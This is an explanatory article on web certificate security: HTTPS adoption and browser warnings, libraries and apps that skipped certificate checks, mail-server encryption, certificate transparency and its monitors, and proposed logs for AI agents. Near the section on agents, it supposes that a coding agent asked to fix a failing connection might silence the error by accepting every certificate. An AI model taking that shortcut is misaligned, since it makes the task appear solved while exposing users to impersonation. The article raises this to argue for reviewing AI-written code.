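| July 2018 | Chrome 68 puts the label on every HTTP page | 64% in Chrome on Android, over 75% on Macs (2017) |
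| October 2026 | Chrome asks before opening public HTTP sites | 98% on Windows, over 99% on Android and Macs (public sites, 2025) |

The browser makers counted these shares themselves. Kerschbaumer and colleagues report the Firefox figure, Felt and Schechter (2016) announced the desktop majority on Google's security blog, and Neowin's *More Chrome traffic is encrypted than ever before* relayed the figures for 2017.

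HTTPS adoption looks faster when measured by page loads than by websites, because a few large sites receive most visits. In February 2017, when most desktop browsing already used HTTPS, Felt and colleagues found that only 10% of roughly a million popular sites sent visitors to HTTPS by default. Another 30% supported HTTPS but used HTTP unless visitors asked for the secure version.

### Asking before opening an HTTP page

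Growth in HTTPS use levelled off after 2020, and the "Not secure" label could do little about the remaining HTTP traffic. Many addresses use HTTP only briefly, to redirect the visitor to an HTTPS page, so the label never appears. Users often overlook the label when it does appear. It also appears too late, after the browser has made the insecure connection, as DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*.

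In 2022 Chrome added an optional setting that tries HTTPS first and asks the user before falling back to HTTP. Google planned to enable it first for more than a billion users who had chosen stronger protection, then make it the default for everyone in October 2026. DeBlasio and colleagues announced on October 21 that the change had reached all users. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* that, according to Google, no other browser had made this the default. Users can still continue to an HTTP site or turn the setting off.

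The prompt affects a small share of page loads. In 2025 about 2% of Chrome's page loads from public sites on Windows still used HTTP, about 3% on Linux and under 1% on Android and Macs. The prompt appears on at most that share of loads, because Chrome doesn't ask again about a site the user has allowed unless she stays away for two weeks. In an earlier trial, prompts appeared on considerably fewer than 3% of page loads, and the median user saw less than one a week. For the launch itself, Google reports that nearly 95% of desktop users saw no prompt in a given week, and fewer than 1% saw three or more.

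In 2015, more than half of all page loads used HTTP, so users would have seen the same prompt constantly and either learned to click through it or changed browsers. Thompson and colleagues say that stronger measures became possible only once HTTPS adoption reached today's level.

Chrome also exempts sites that can't obtain a certificate. The address 192.168.0.1, for instance, leads to a different router in each home, so it has no single owner for a certificate authority to verify. An attacker would have to be on the same local network to interfere, which limits the risk.

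HTTPS use varies widely between countries. In data from more than 140 million Firefox users in early 2025, Kerschbaumer and colleagues found that HTTPS accounted for 98% of page loads in Denmark, 71.5% in Indonesia and 51.2% in Sudan. These figures include local addresses, so they overstate the number of insecure public sites. Still, Chrome users in Sudan probably see the prompt far more often than users in Denmark, although they can't control whether a site gets a certificate.

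Firefox has a gentler feature, which Mozilla was extending to ordinary browsing in 2025. It tries HTTPS first and, if that fails, opens the HTTP version without asking, which happened in about 14% of attempts. This protects users from links that use HTTP unnecessarily, but not from an attacker who blocks the secure connection to force the fallback. Chrome's prompt gives users a chance to stop, though they have to judge the risk themselves.

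### Why browser makers stopped relying on users

For most of the web's history, browsers displayed a padlock on secure pages, and users had to notice when it was missing, which most people don't. In a 2007 experiment by Stuart Schechter and colleagues, all the participants entered their passwords during online banking tasks even after the researchers removed the padlock and the "https" from the browser.

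Browser makers also tried displaying a company's name beside its web address if the company had bought an Extended Validation certificate, for which the authority checks the buyer's legal identity. GoDaddy, a hosting company, charged $199 for one in 2018, compared with $60 for an ordinary certificate.

Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, tested whether the name affected users' behavior. For two weeks in January 2019, they hid it from 1% of Chrome's users and compared them with another 1% who still saw it, with millions of users in each group. If people relied on the name, hiding it should have made them leave the page more often, or submit fewer forms and card details. Most of these measures did not change. Users who saw the name were more likely to click on it, and among the 20 most popular sites that had a name, hiding it slightly reduced visits to one.

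The experiment simulated a fake site that copies a real one perfectly but lacks its certificate, so it doesn't show how people would react to a missing company name on a page with an obviously wrong address. It also couldn't detect someone who grew suspicious and entered a throwaway password. But the researchers' surveys supported its result. They tested 14 variations on how browsers display company names and web addresses, and none significantly improved people's understanding of a login page. Chrome removed the company name from the address bar later in 2019.

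People who noticed the padlock often trusted it too much. *It builds trust with the customers* (von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, 2022) reports a survey of 1,880 Chrome users in the United States. Just 11% understood that the padlock refers only to the connection. Another 59% expected a secure connection along with other protections, and 30% expected only other things, such as protection from phishing.

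The survey also showed participants an unfamiliar online shop. With a padlock in the address bar, 74% said they would probably order, compared with 50% without it. The shop was the same in both cases, so participants were treating the padlock as a recommendation, though nobody had recommended the shop. The gap could be smaller in practice, because people may be less attentive when they are really shopping than when a survey asks them to judge a site.

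A phishing site can display the padlock too. Anyone can register shop-example.com and get a free certificate for it, because the authority confirms only that the applicant controls that domain. By 2023 nearly all phishing sites used HTTPS, according to Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023), and the FBI was warning people not to take the padlock as a sign of safety. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite an experiment in which more participants clicked on phishing links or entered passwords on phishing sites when the browser showed signs of HTTPS. The certificate check still works as intended on such a site, because the customer is connected to shop-example.com and nobody else can read what she sends.

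Google replaced Chrome's padlock in September 2023 with a neutral icon that opens the site's settings, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. Chrome now shows no special indicator for secure connections but still shows warnings for insecure ones.

Active warnings work better than icons, though their design matters. Mirian and colleagues describe studies in which Firefox users clicked through certificate warnings far less often than Chrome users, and a redesign of Chrome's warning stopped 30% more users from clicking through.

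Even a good protection reaches few people if they have to turn it on themselves. About two million Firefox users enabled the mode that asks before loading an insecure page, and about a third of them later switched it off. Kerschbaumer and colleagues concluded that people need security by default.

### Which cause did the most?

The best evidence on small sites suggests that hosting companies strongly influenced whether they adopted HTTPS. Mirian and colleagues examined a million popular sites in August 2017 and found that about 60% of the top 10,000 supported HTTPS, compared with 45% of the rest. Among the less popular sites, support depended heavily on where the site was hosted.

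| Where the less popular site was hosted | Share with working HTTPS | What the company offered |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 80.6% | Free, switched on automatically |
| Amazon | 60.0% | Free, though one service charged more per connection |
| OVH | 49.2% | Free, switched on automatically |
| GoDaddy | 23.8% | Mostly for a fee |
| The owner's own servers | 25.4% | Owner does the work |

The researchers estimated that if the 20 largest hosts of less popular sites had moved all their customers to HTTPS, the share would have risen to 69%.

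Automatic HTTPS can't be the whole explanation, because OVH offered it too and was barely above average. OVH may have had many older sites from before the change, and companies that chose Cloudflare may have cared more about security. But another result in the study supports the idea that defaults matter. Let's Encrypt offered a free tool that made installation easy on some server software, yet sites running that software were no more likely to have HTTPS than others. Site owners still had to know about the tool and take the time to run it.

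Price mattered too, particularly for small sites. Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates for free, had issued 17% of the certificates on less popular sites and 4% of those on the top 10,000. When less popular sites changed certificate authority, 29% moved to Let's Encrypt, compared with 7.7% of top sites. Free certificates also made it cheap for hosting companies to enable HTTPS for all their customers, so the effect of price is hard to separate from that of the hosting companies.

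The effect of the labels is harder to see. More than half of desktop page loads already used HTTPS in November 2016, before Chrome labelled any page "Not secure", so the labels can't have caused the early growth by themselves. But site owners knew the labels were coming and may have switched early to avoid them. In 2017, 71 of the top 100 sites used HTTPS by default, up from 37 a year earlier. The first labels appeared that year, but free certificates were also spreading quickly.

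Felt and colleagues attributed the switch among top sites to public demand and the features reserved for secure pages, and the growth among smaller sites to Let's Encrypt and publishing platforms. Eight years later, Kerschbaumer and colleagues listed much the same causes and did not try to say how much each mattered. No comparable group of sites went without the free certificates or the labels, so the adoption figures alone can't show what each contributed. The causes also depended on one another. Browsers could hardly have penalised small sites for lacking a certificate that cost hundreds of dollars, and hosting companies had more reason to install certificates once browsers began to show warnings on their customers' pages.

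The October 2026 prompt is a somewhat cleaner test of whether penalties work, because certificates have been free for more than ten years. If the remaining public HTTP sites now switch quickly, the prompt will be a large part of the reason. But Google also contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic and urged them to move, so the prompt won't be the only possible cause.

Browser makers could apply pressure gradually because there were so few of them. A website that wants visitors has to work in Chrome, whatever its owner thinks of HTTPS, and few sites would buy certificates from an authority that Chrome doesn't trust. In Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (December 3, 2026), the Chrome team said it intends to stop trusting one type of certificate authority key, P-256, from March 15, 2027, as part of a faster move to newer cryptography. Sites whose certificates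 depend on such a key have a little over three months to replace them before visitors see a full-page warning.

Browser makers have still been careful about refusing pages outright, because a user who can't open a page in one browser can try another, and because many old sites have nobody left to install a certificate. Kerschbaumer and colleagues reject a complete block on HTTP because it would make old content permanently inaccessible. They suggest that browsers could someday refuse HTTP only on sites created after a fixed date, but they have not found a reliable way to tell how old a site is.

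## Why is a check skipped, or its result ignored?

Most software that has to check certificates runs outside the browser. When the headphones shop charges a customer's card, its server opens an HTTPS connection to a payment company, and a code library on that server has to run the same checks a browser would. If the library skips them, the payment still goes through and nobody sees a warning. Phone apps, mail servers and AI agents are in the same position. A missing check causes no trouble until an attacker exploits it, so it can stay missing for years.

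### Payment libraries that accepted false certificates

In *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (2012), Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues tested how programs other than browsers behaved under attack. They altered DNS answers in their laboratory so that a program trying to reach Amazon, PayPal or a bank connected instead to their own server, which presented certificates that a program should reject.

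| Certificate offered | Why a program should refuse it |
|---|---|
| Self-signed, with the right name | No trusted authority vouches for it |
| Self-signed, with the wrong name | No authority vouches for it, and the name doesn't match |
| Genuine, but for an unrelated domain | The name doesn't match |

A program failed if it went ahead with any of them. The researchers then read or decompiled its code to find the cause. The attack did not need a stolen key or a dishonest certificate authority, so every failure came from a mistake in the program or in a library it used.

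The programs that failed included Amazon's and PayPal's libraries for online merchants, payment modules in four open-source shopping carts, and Chase's Android banking app. Anyone running a malicious Wi-Fi hotspot could have collected the passwords of Chase's customers. The researchers described individual programs and gave no overall failure rate.

The encryption libraries were mostly correct, but programmers misused them. Amazon's merchant library for PHP relied on curl, a tool for fetching data over the internet. One curl setting took true or false and controlled whether a trusted authority had to vouch for the certificate. A similar-looking setting took a number, where 2 required the certificate's name to match the site and 1 required only that the certificate contain some name. Amazon's programmers set both to "true". PHP converted the "true" in the number setting to 1, which overrode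 the safe default of 2 and turned off name matching. PayPal introduced the same fault in April 2012 while fixing a version that had checked nothing. Curl's default settings would have given both companies a working check.

Later versions of curl, starting with 7.28.1, returned an error for the value 1 and left the setting unchanged. Since version 7.66.0, curl has treated 1 the same as 2, so a programmer who repeats Amazon's mistake now gets the full check.

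Sometimes the program ran the check but ignored the result. Lynx, a text-only browser that other software often runs automatically, checked certificates with a function that reported some faults through its return value and others only through a separate status value. Lynx looked at the status value only when the return value was negative. For a certificate from an untrusted authority, the function recorded the fault in the status value but returned zero, so Lynx carried on.

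A shop's own programmers often couldn't see the problem because it was several layers below their own code. Version 3 of Apache HttpClient, a Java library for web connections, never compared the server's name with the name on its certificate. Its developers fixed that in version 4, but several years later other widely used libraries still included version 3, and every program built on them inherited the fault.

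### Test settings that reached customers

Phone apps had similar faults. Fahl, Harbach and colleagues (2013), in *Rethinking SSL Development in an Appified World*, report that their earlier scan of 13,500 popular free Android apps found 1,074 (8%) with code that accepted any certificate or any hostname. They then intercepted the connections of iPhone apps, and 98 (14%) of the 697 that used encryption exposed sensitive information, even though Apple reviews apps before publishing them.

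The researchers wrote to 78 developers of vulnerable apps. Thirty-nine answered and 14 agreed to an interview. Five of the 14 had switched off the check because their test servers used self-signed certificates, and had forgotten to switch it back on before release. Two of those five saw no problem even after the researchers explained it, arguing that someone had inspected the app's traffic and found it properly encrypted. But encryption doesn't help if the app is connected to an attacker, and only the certificate check can rule that out.

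Another developer had used a self-signed certificate in the finished product because certificate authorities charged for theirs. Let's Encrypt has since removed that reason by issuing certificates for free. Some developers had copied code from online forums. Forum threads about accepting all certificates had more than 30,000 views, while threads about pinning, which makes the check stricter, had fewer than 600.

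Apps that refused the false certificate rarely explained why. Of the 599 that resisted the attack, 287 failed to connect, hung or crashed. The other 312 showed a message, but only 58 mentioned the certificate. The rest gave other explanations, such as a wrong password or a lost internet connection. Such a message gives users no reason to suspect an attack, and a developer who sees it is likely to look for a way to get rid of the message.

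### What new defaults changed

Until version 2.7.9, Python's standard web functions encrypted connections but did not check certificates. The documentation warned about this in a bright pink box, but *PEP 476* (Gaynor, 2014), the proposal that changed the default, describes many users as unaware of it and shocked to find out. Python now checks certificates unless the programmer opts out. Gaynor wrote that a strict default would break few legitimate connections because browsers had already pushed most websites to use correct certificates. He left out mail, where incorrect certificates were far more common.

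The new checks were harder to introduce on private networks. Coghlan (2014), another Python developer, wrote in the mailing-list debate that most organisations still relied on defences at the edge of their networks and tolerated skipped checks inside them. He called this a terrible but incredibly common idea. Python's *PEP 493* later gave administrators tools to install the new version without accepting the new checks at the same time.

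Google made larger changes on Android. Fahl and colleagues had proposed replacing custom checking code with simple settings, and in 2016 Android 7 added a settings file based on a similar idea. Developers can list test certificates in its debug section, which has no effect in apps published through Google Play. In 2016 and 2017 Google announced that Google Play would block apps with several kinds of unsafe checking code. In 2018 Android 9 made HTTPS the default for app connections, and by late 2019 Google Play required new apps and updates to adopt that version's defaults.

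*Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android* (Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues, 2020) examined 1,335,322 free apps. Only 99,212, about 7%, had custom settings, so Google could improve the settings of the other 93% with little work from their developers. But 89% of the apps with custom settings weakened the default security.

Blocking unsafe apps worked less well. When the researchers tried to publish deliberately vulnerable apps, Google Play caught only trivial cases. They also found vulnerable checking code in 5,511 of 15,000 current apps (37%). Some of that code may never run, and the sample differs from the one in 2012, so the figures don't show that apps got worse. The fault persists partly because Google kept the old programming interfaces and an app's own code can override the settings file. According to *Racing for TLS Certificate Validation* (2024), that code often comes from third-party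 libraries, some of which replace the check for every connection the app makes.

### Mail servers that encrypt to anyone

When the shop emails a receipt, its mail server becomes the relying party, because it should confirm that it has reached the customer's real mail server. To start encryption, the receiving server announces that it can encrypt, and the sending server accepts. An attacker on the network can delete the announcement so that the message travels unencrypted, or redirect the connection and present their own certificate.

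If email senders had refused bad certificates, a lot of mail would not have been delivered. *TLS in the wild* (2015) reported that many mail servers had broken or self-signed certificates, and inferred that many senders were ignoring certificate errors. The paper judged that mail operators had good reason to put delivery first.

Most email senders still accept any certificate. Ashiq, Fiebig and Chung (2025), in *Unraveling the Complexities of MTA-STS Deployment and Management in Securing Email*, analysed test emails from 2,394 sending domains, collected between February 2023 and November 2024. By default, 93.2% of the domains encrypted but accepted any certificate, and only 1.3% always required a valid one. The senders had volunteered for an email security test, so the share that always requires a valid certificate may be even lower among senders in general.

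MTA-STS, a standard from 2018, lets a receiving domain announce that its servers always have valid certificates, much as HSTS does for websites. The domain publishes a DNS record and a policy file at a fixed HTTPS address. The file lists the domain's mail servers, how long senders should remember the policy, and one of three modes.

| Mode | What a sender does if the certificate check fails |
|---|---|
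| enforce | Does not deliver to that server, and tries again later |
| testing | Delivers anyway, and may send the domain a report |
| none | Delivers as if the domain had no policy |

The standard *SMTP MTA Strict Transport Security (MTA-STS)* (Margolis, Risher et al., 2018) requires a sender that can't fetch a domain's policy file to use a stored copy if it has one that is still current. Otherwise, the sender must deliver the mail as though the domain had no policy. An attacker can therefore defeat the protection by blocking the first fetch, but not by blocking a later one while the stored copy is current.

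This rule avoids losing mail, but it also hides mistakes. In September 2024 Ashiq and colleagues found MTA-STS records on about 68,000 of 87 million domains, and 29.6% of those were set up incorrectly. Only 3.2% of the faulty domains risked losing mail from senders that check. Most faults were in the web server that holds the policy file. When that server fails, mail keeps arriving without the protection, so the owner has no reason to notice. The researchers emailed the 20,144 faulty domains, and more than 5,000 messages bounced. About 10% of the domains were later fixed, though not necessarily because of the email.

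MTA-STS errors were more common when different providers ran a domain's mail servers and its policy file. The file didn't match the servers for 640 of 18,922 such domains, compared with one of 7,492 where the same provider ran both. About half of the surveyed administrators who had deployed MTA-STS named operational complexity as the main obstacle.

Of the sending domains, 19.6% did check MTA-STS policies. Few receiving domains publish one, so the shortage is larger on the receiving side. Many policies also never reach enforcement. *MTA-STS adoption* (2026), by URIports, a company that hosts such policies, found about 45% of them in testing mode, a share that had hardly changed in three years. URIports calls testing a transitional phase, but the stable share is equally consistent with owners publishing a cautious policy and never returning to it, as many did with DMARC.

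### When nobody answers the question

A certificate can pass every test in the browser and still be dangerous if a thief has copied its private key. The owner can ask the certificate authority to revoke the certificate, but relying parties then have to learn that it was revoked. At first they downloaded the authority's list of revoked certificates, which could grow long. Later, browsers could query the authority about a single certificate through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) and receive a signed answer.

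If the certificate authority's OCSP server didn't answer, browsers generally opened the page anyway, which engineers call soft failure. Refusing would have made every site with that authority's certificates unreachable whenever the server went down. But a thief who wants to use a stolen key has to intercept the customer's connection to the shop, and from there he can usually block the browser's request to the authority too. The check therefore protected customers much less against attackers than against accidents.

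Other software often didn't check whether a certificate had been revoked. Georgiev and colleagues found that OpenSSL, a common encryption library, could do so only if the program using it supplied a list of revoked certificates, and the programs they analysed did not. Python's encryption module offered no way to check for revocation. The MTA-STS standard allows mail servers to check but does not require it.

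Browser makers moved the check onto the user's computer. They collect revocations from the certificate authorities and send them to browsers in updates, so the browser can look up a certificate without querying a server. To hide a revocation, an attacker would have to block the updates well before the attack. Let's Encrypt has closed its OCSP service and publishes lists of revoked certificates instead.

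Shorter-lived certificates reduce the need for revocation. If a thief copies a key at a random moment, a 90-day certificate has 45 days left on average and a six-day certificate has three. A site with a six-day certificate has to renew every few days, so it depends on its certificate authority more often. But it can start renewing early and retry for days, whereas a browser can wait only seconds for an OCSP answer.

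### Agents that have to check others

An AI agent becomes a relying party when it connects to a tool or another agent, and the common protocols leave much of the checking to the agent's developer. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to outside tools and data. Otsuka and colleagues note that MCP deliberately leaves identity out of scope, although it now supports OAuth 2.1, a standard for granting limited access.

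In Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), agents find each other through agent cards, files that describe what an agent does and how to reach it. The provider can sign the card. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that the signature protects the card's integrity, but that A2A leaves decisions about identity and authority to other protocols. An agent that verifies the signature must still check whether the key belongs to the company named on the card. Their evaluation covers the standards, not running software, so it doesn't show how many agents make either check.

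The merchant libraries of 2012 failed at a similar point, where a protocol left part of the check to each programmer. Otsuka and colleagues found that vendors issue agent credentials in incompatible formats and with different lists of trusted issuers, so agent developers may have to get that part right several times.

Code written by AI models could bring back the old faults. Oltrogge and colleagues cite a 2017 study of the programming forum Stack Overflow, which found that unsafe certificate handling was the most common kind of insecure code there. The public code that models are trained on probably includes many such examples. A coding agent told to fix a failing connection could also take the same shortcut as Fahl's developers and remove the error with one line that accepts every certificate. These are reasons to check AI-written code for the fault, but they don't show how often it occurs.

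In Python, the function that skips the check has "unverified" in its name, so a reviewer or an automated scan can search for it. Georgiev and colleagues wanted libraries to go further and describe the consequence of each option, for example: "Anyone can impersonate the server. Ok or not?"

### A check that is hard to get wrong

Suppose the headphones shop wants to verify the signatures on agents' orders. One library might give its programmers separate functions for the signature, the dates, the key's address and the digest of the order. A programmer who forgets one has a check that appears to work, because genuine orders pass. A safer library does everything in one call:

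```
operator = verify_agent(request)
```

The call returns the operator's address only if every test succeeds. Otherwise, it stops the program with an error identifying the fault. Undecided and unsigned requests need separate outcomes that the programmer must handle explicitly. Test keys belong in a setting that has no effect on the live site, like Android's debug section.

The call should also run on the shop's own server with keys already in storage. Margolis and colleagues recommend that mail servers refresh stored MTA-STS policies before they expire, and suggest doing so once a day. They also recommend alerting an administrator when a refresh fails. A shop that did the same with key lists could keep verifying a known operator's agents during a short outage at that operator. It would need to fetch keys while the customer waits only when the operator is unfamiliar.

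A signature-checking library can safely refuse orders with invalid signatures from the start, but the default for unsigned orders is harder to choose. Most agents don't sign yet, so many shops would switch off a library that refused every unsigned order. The library can let each shop set limits on unsigned orders instead.

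## How did certificate transparency come to be enforced, and who reads the logs?

A program that runs every certificate check correctly will still accept a false certificate if a trusted authority issued it. In the summer of 2011 an intruder exploited this against people in Iran by breaking into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that browsers trusted worldwide. According to *Black Tulip* (2012), the investigation report by the security firm Fox-IT, the intruder got into DigiNotar's outer network on June 17, reached the certificate-issuing servers on July 1, and issued the first false certificate on July 10. One false certificate covered every address directly under google.com. Anyone who held its private key and intercepted a Gmail user's connection could use it to pass all four of the browser's tests.

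DigiNotar noticed the break-in on July 19 and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but it missed the Google certificate. It also kept the breach secret. Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011) recounts that the breach came out only after someone in Iran wrote on a forum about a browser warning on logging in to Gmail. Chrome showed the warning because it had a built-in list of the keys trusted to certify Google's own sites, while other browsers accepted the certificate.

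By then the attack had affected roughly 300,000 users. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not say whether there were more, because the intruder had controlled the servers and tampered with the issuing records stored on them. Google had no way to find out what another company had issued in its name. Google engineers developed certificate transparency in response to this kind of failure, and it lets domain owners find out which certificates have been issued in their names.

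### How a certificate gets into a log

Suppose the headphones shop asks for a new certificate.

1. The certificate authority drafts the certificate and sends the draft, called a precertificate, to at least two public logs.
2. Each log immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which is its operator's promise to add the entry, normally within 24 hours.
3. The authority puts these promises into the certificate, signs it and gives it to the shop.
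4. When a customer connects, the browser looks for the promises and refuses a certificate that lacks them.

Each log arranges its entries in a hash tree. It hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. With four entries:

```
left  = H(H(entry 1), H(entry 2))
right = H(H(entry 3), H(entry 4))
root  = H(left, right)
```

The operator signs and publishes the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, it needs to supply only H(entry 4) and the value called left, which together form an inclusion proof. The person checking hashes entry 3, combines the result with those two values, and compares the outcome with the signed root. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a billion entries needs 30 hashes (2^30 is about 1.07 billion), or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each.

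If the log operator changed or deleted an old entry, the root hash would change too. A short proof shows that today's tree contains yesterday's tree unaltered.

### Browsers check the promise

Browsers do not normally request the inclusion proof. Eric Rescorla, a security engineer formerly at Mozilla, explains why in *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (Educated Guesswork, 2023). If an authority had to wait for the proof, and the log published a new tree once a day, a site would wait 12 hours on average for its certificate. A site whose certificate had just expired would be offline all that time. The designers accepted a signed promise instead because a log can issue one immediately.

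The drawback is that a dishonest authority could collude with dishonest log operators, who would sign the promises but never publish the entry, so the shop would have nothing to find. Chrome makes this harder by requiring promises from two approved logs, or three if the certificate lasts more than 180 days. At the end of 2023, it accepted logs from only six operators.

A browser could ask the log for the proof later, but the request would tell the log's operator which site the user had visited. Chrome instead audits a small sample of connections through Google. With the default settings, it sends Google a partial identifier that many promises share, so Google can't tell which one the user saw. If Google has no record of a promised entry it should know about, the browser uploads the certificate and the site's name. The audit depends on Google being honest, and it can catch a log that omitted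 a promised entry only after a user has accepted the certificate. An attacker who rarely uses a certificate may also escape the sample.

Cloudflare and Chrome have started an experiment that Cloudflare announced with Merkle Tree Certificates, which build the proof of inclusion into the certificate.

### Why enforcement took less time than HTTPS

| Date | Browser | Certificates covered | Penalty for missing promises |
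|---|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2015 | Chrome | Extended Validation | The company's name disappears from the address bar |
| June 1, 2016 | Chrome | New ones from Symantec | Chrome rejects the certificate |
| April 30, 2018 | Chrome | All issued after this date | Full-page warning |
| October 15, 2018 | Apple's | All issued after this date | Apple's software doesn't trust the certificate |
| February 4, 2025 | Firefox on desktop | All from authorities in Mozilla's program | The connection fails |

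Chrome's dates come from Google's *Certificate Transparency*, a guide in the browser's source code. Spann and Basile (2018) gave Apple's date in *Apple Program Updates*, and Keeler (2025) announced Mozilla's in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*.

Google required Symantec, then a large certificate authority, to log its certificates because it had issued test certificates for 76 domains it didn't own, some of them Google's, and for 2,458 unregistered domains. In October 2016 Google announced that it wanted the same rule for every authority. The following April it changed the date to suit other browsers, according to *Certificate Transparency in Chrome* (Sleevi, 2017). Chrome 68 began refusing unlogged certificates on July 24, 2018, according to the US government notice *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements* (2018). That was 21 months after Google's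 announcement. By comparison, Chrome still lets users open HTTP pages.

The difference is mostly in who had to do the work. Moving to HTTPS required changes at millions of websites, while logging required changes at a limited number of certificate authorities. Website owners did nothing, because their next certificate came with the logs' promises to record it. Chrome also exempted certificates issued before the deadline. The authorities' rules limited most certificates to about three years, so the exempt ones expired without anyone having to replace them early. By the time Chrome started refusing certificates, nearly all new ones complied, so it blocked very few honest sites.

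Certificate authorities had little reason to take part. Rescorla points out that logging doesn't protect an authority's customers, because an attacker can get the false certificate from a different authority. Hardenize's *Certificate Transparency Policies Diverge with Apple's Update* (2021) notes that no formal rule obliges authorities to log, but a browser as popular as Chrome can make logging a condition of acceptance. Google would lose users if Chrome failed on many sites, so to make its threat believable it also reduced the authorities' work. They could get instant promises that their certificates would be logged, and leave the difficult job of running logs to others. In 2023, DigiCert's log had to be retired after one bit in an entry flipped, and Cloudflare's missed the 24-hour limit for adding thousands of certificates during an outage.

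The requirement is much weaker outside the main browsers. According to Google's guide, written before the 2018 deadline, enforcement was off by default in other programs built on Chromium because they might not update fast enough to keep up with changes in the logs. Many AI agents browse with Chromium, so some may accept an unlogged certificate that Chrome would reject.

### Someone has to read the logs

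The promises don't show that the shop asked for the certificate. If DigiNotar's intruder repeated the attack now, he could submit the false Google certificate to the logs, collect the promises and pass Chrome's check for them. Google would have to find the log entry and have the certificate revoked.

Programs that watch the logs for suspicious certificates are called monitors. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) assumed that hosting companies, content delivery networks and certificate authorities would run them for their customers. The shop can run its own, but in 2018 it would have had to download about 28 gigabytes a day to cover even the smallest adequate set of logs, according to *The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2021). In practice, small site owners use a monitoring service.

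Li and colleagues tested five of these services in October 2018 and January 2019 by searching for the certificates of 6,000 websites. They had no complete list to compare with, so they combined the results of all five and counted what each service had missed.

| Service | Missing, 1,000 most popular sites | Missing, sites ranked 500,000 to one million |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | 12.6% | 0.2% |
| crt.sh | 14.4% | 0.8% |
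| Facebook | 34.0% | 6.0% |
| SSLMate | 47.1% | 0.9% |
| Google | 52.3% | 6.7% |

Andrew Ayer, who founded SSLMate, rejected the findings in a mailing-list discussion that Kimura (2023) opened under the title *Reliability of Monitors*. He wrote that the researchers had at first read only the first page of multi-page results. They corrected some errors after he complained, but he said their method could still count a certificate as missing when his service had returned it in another form. They also hit limits that SSLMate sets for very large domains but lifts on request. He said they never showed him a properly logged certificate that his service had actually missed.

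His reply makes the percentages doubtful, at least for SSLMate, but some monitors did have faults that an attacker could use. *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared six services over 52 days in early 2020 and found 14 problems in their design or implementation. Entrust's search, for example, was case-sensitive. Browsers ignore case in domain names, so a false certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm" would work, but someone searching Entrust for "www.facebook.com" would not see it.

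A domain owner can't easily tell whether a monitor found nothing or didn't look properly. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) proposes that monitors issue receipts for the entries they have received, so that an owner who later finds a false certificate can show that the monitor ignored it. The owner would still have to come across the certificate, for instance by visiting its own site as an ordinary customer would.

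Even with these gaps, the logs have exposed serious failures at certificate authorities, and browsers have stopped trusting several as a result. Rescorla argues that much of the benefit comes from catching honest mistakes, which authorities don't try to hide.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

One such mistake went unnoticed for a year and a half. Cloudflare runs a public DNS service at the address 1.1.1.1, which millions of devices use to look up websites. Anyone able to impersonate it could send those devices to the wrong sites. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for the address between February 2024 and August 2025 without asking Cloudflare.

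Fina said it had issued the 12 certificates for internal tests and had entered the wrong address. It revoked five within 33 minutes of issue, but the other seven stayed valid for nine days to more than three months. Three were still valid on September 3, 2025, when *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) described them on a public mailing list.

Microsoft and an EU trust service provider trusted Fina. Android, Apple's products, Firefox and Chrome did not, so their users were safe under the default settings. An attacker would also have needed the private keys, which Fina said it had destroyed, and a way to intercept traffic to 1.1.1.1. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse, but said it would probably not see an interception close to the user.

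All twelve certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare didn't notice them, even though it runs its own logs and a monitor that warns customers about certificates for their domains. The monitor didn't send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Cloudflare also hadn't turned alerts on for all its domains, because it receives too many certificates for its own names for staff to review the alerts by hand.

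Outsiders noticed the certificates before Cloudflare did, and one posted about them on the forum Hacker News on September 1. Cloudflare's staff misjudged two private reports over the next two days, then reacted 34 minutes after someone wrote to the mailing list. Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening, and Fina had revoked all of them by the next morning.

Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky because most DNS software doesn't require certificates to be logged. If Fina hadn't logged the certificates, that software would still have accepted them, and nobody reading the logs could have found them.

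### Public logs for AI agents

Several groups now want to keep similar logs of AI agents, some of which would record which agents exist and who registered them. In *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026) propose a registration authority that confirms that an applicant controls a domain, issues certificates for the applicant's agent, and records every change in the agent's registration. Their draft has three levels of verification, and only the highest involves checking the log. GoDaddy already runs a registry of this type, which displays a summary of each agent's log proof with instructions for verifying it.

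Registries could show different versions of a log to different readers. The designers of certificate transparency expected browsers to catch this by comparing signed roots with one another, but Rescorla knows of no browser that does. *Agent Record* (2026), another draft, relies instead on independent witnesses, who countersign each root and publish their signatures where the registry can't alter them.

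The company whose name an impostor might use has the best reason to read a log of agent keys. For agents that use Web Bot Auth, though, an impostor would have to break into the company's site or obtain a false certificate for it, and certificate transparency already covers false certificates. The log would help with break-ins, because the company could spot a key that an intruder had added to its published list. This works only if shops refuse keys that are not in the log, because otherwise the intruder would leave his out. The log could also show which key was valid on the day of a disputed order.

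Marketplaces might also read the logs, and GoDaddy cites them as a reason for building its log. But a marketplace wants to list new agents, so it has less reason than the impersonated company to look for false entries.

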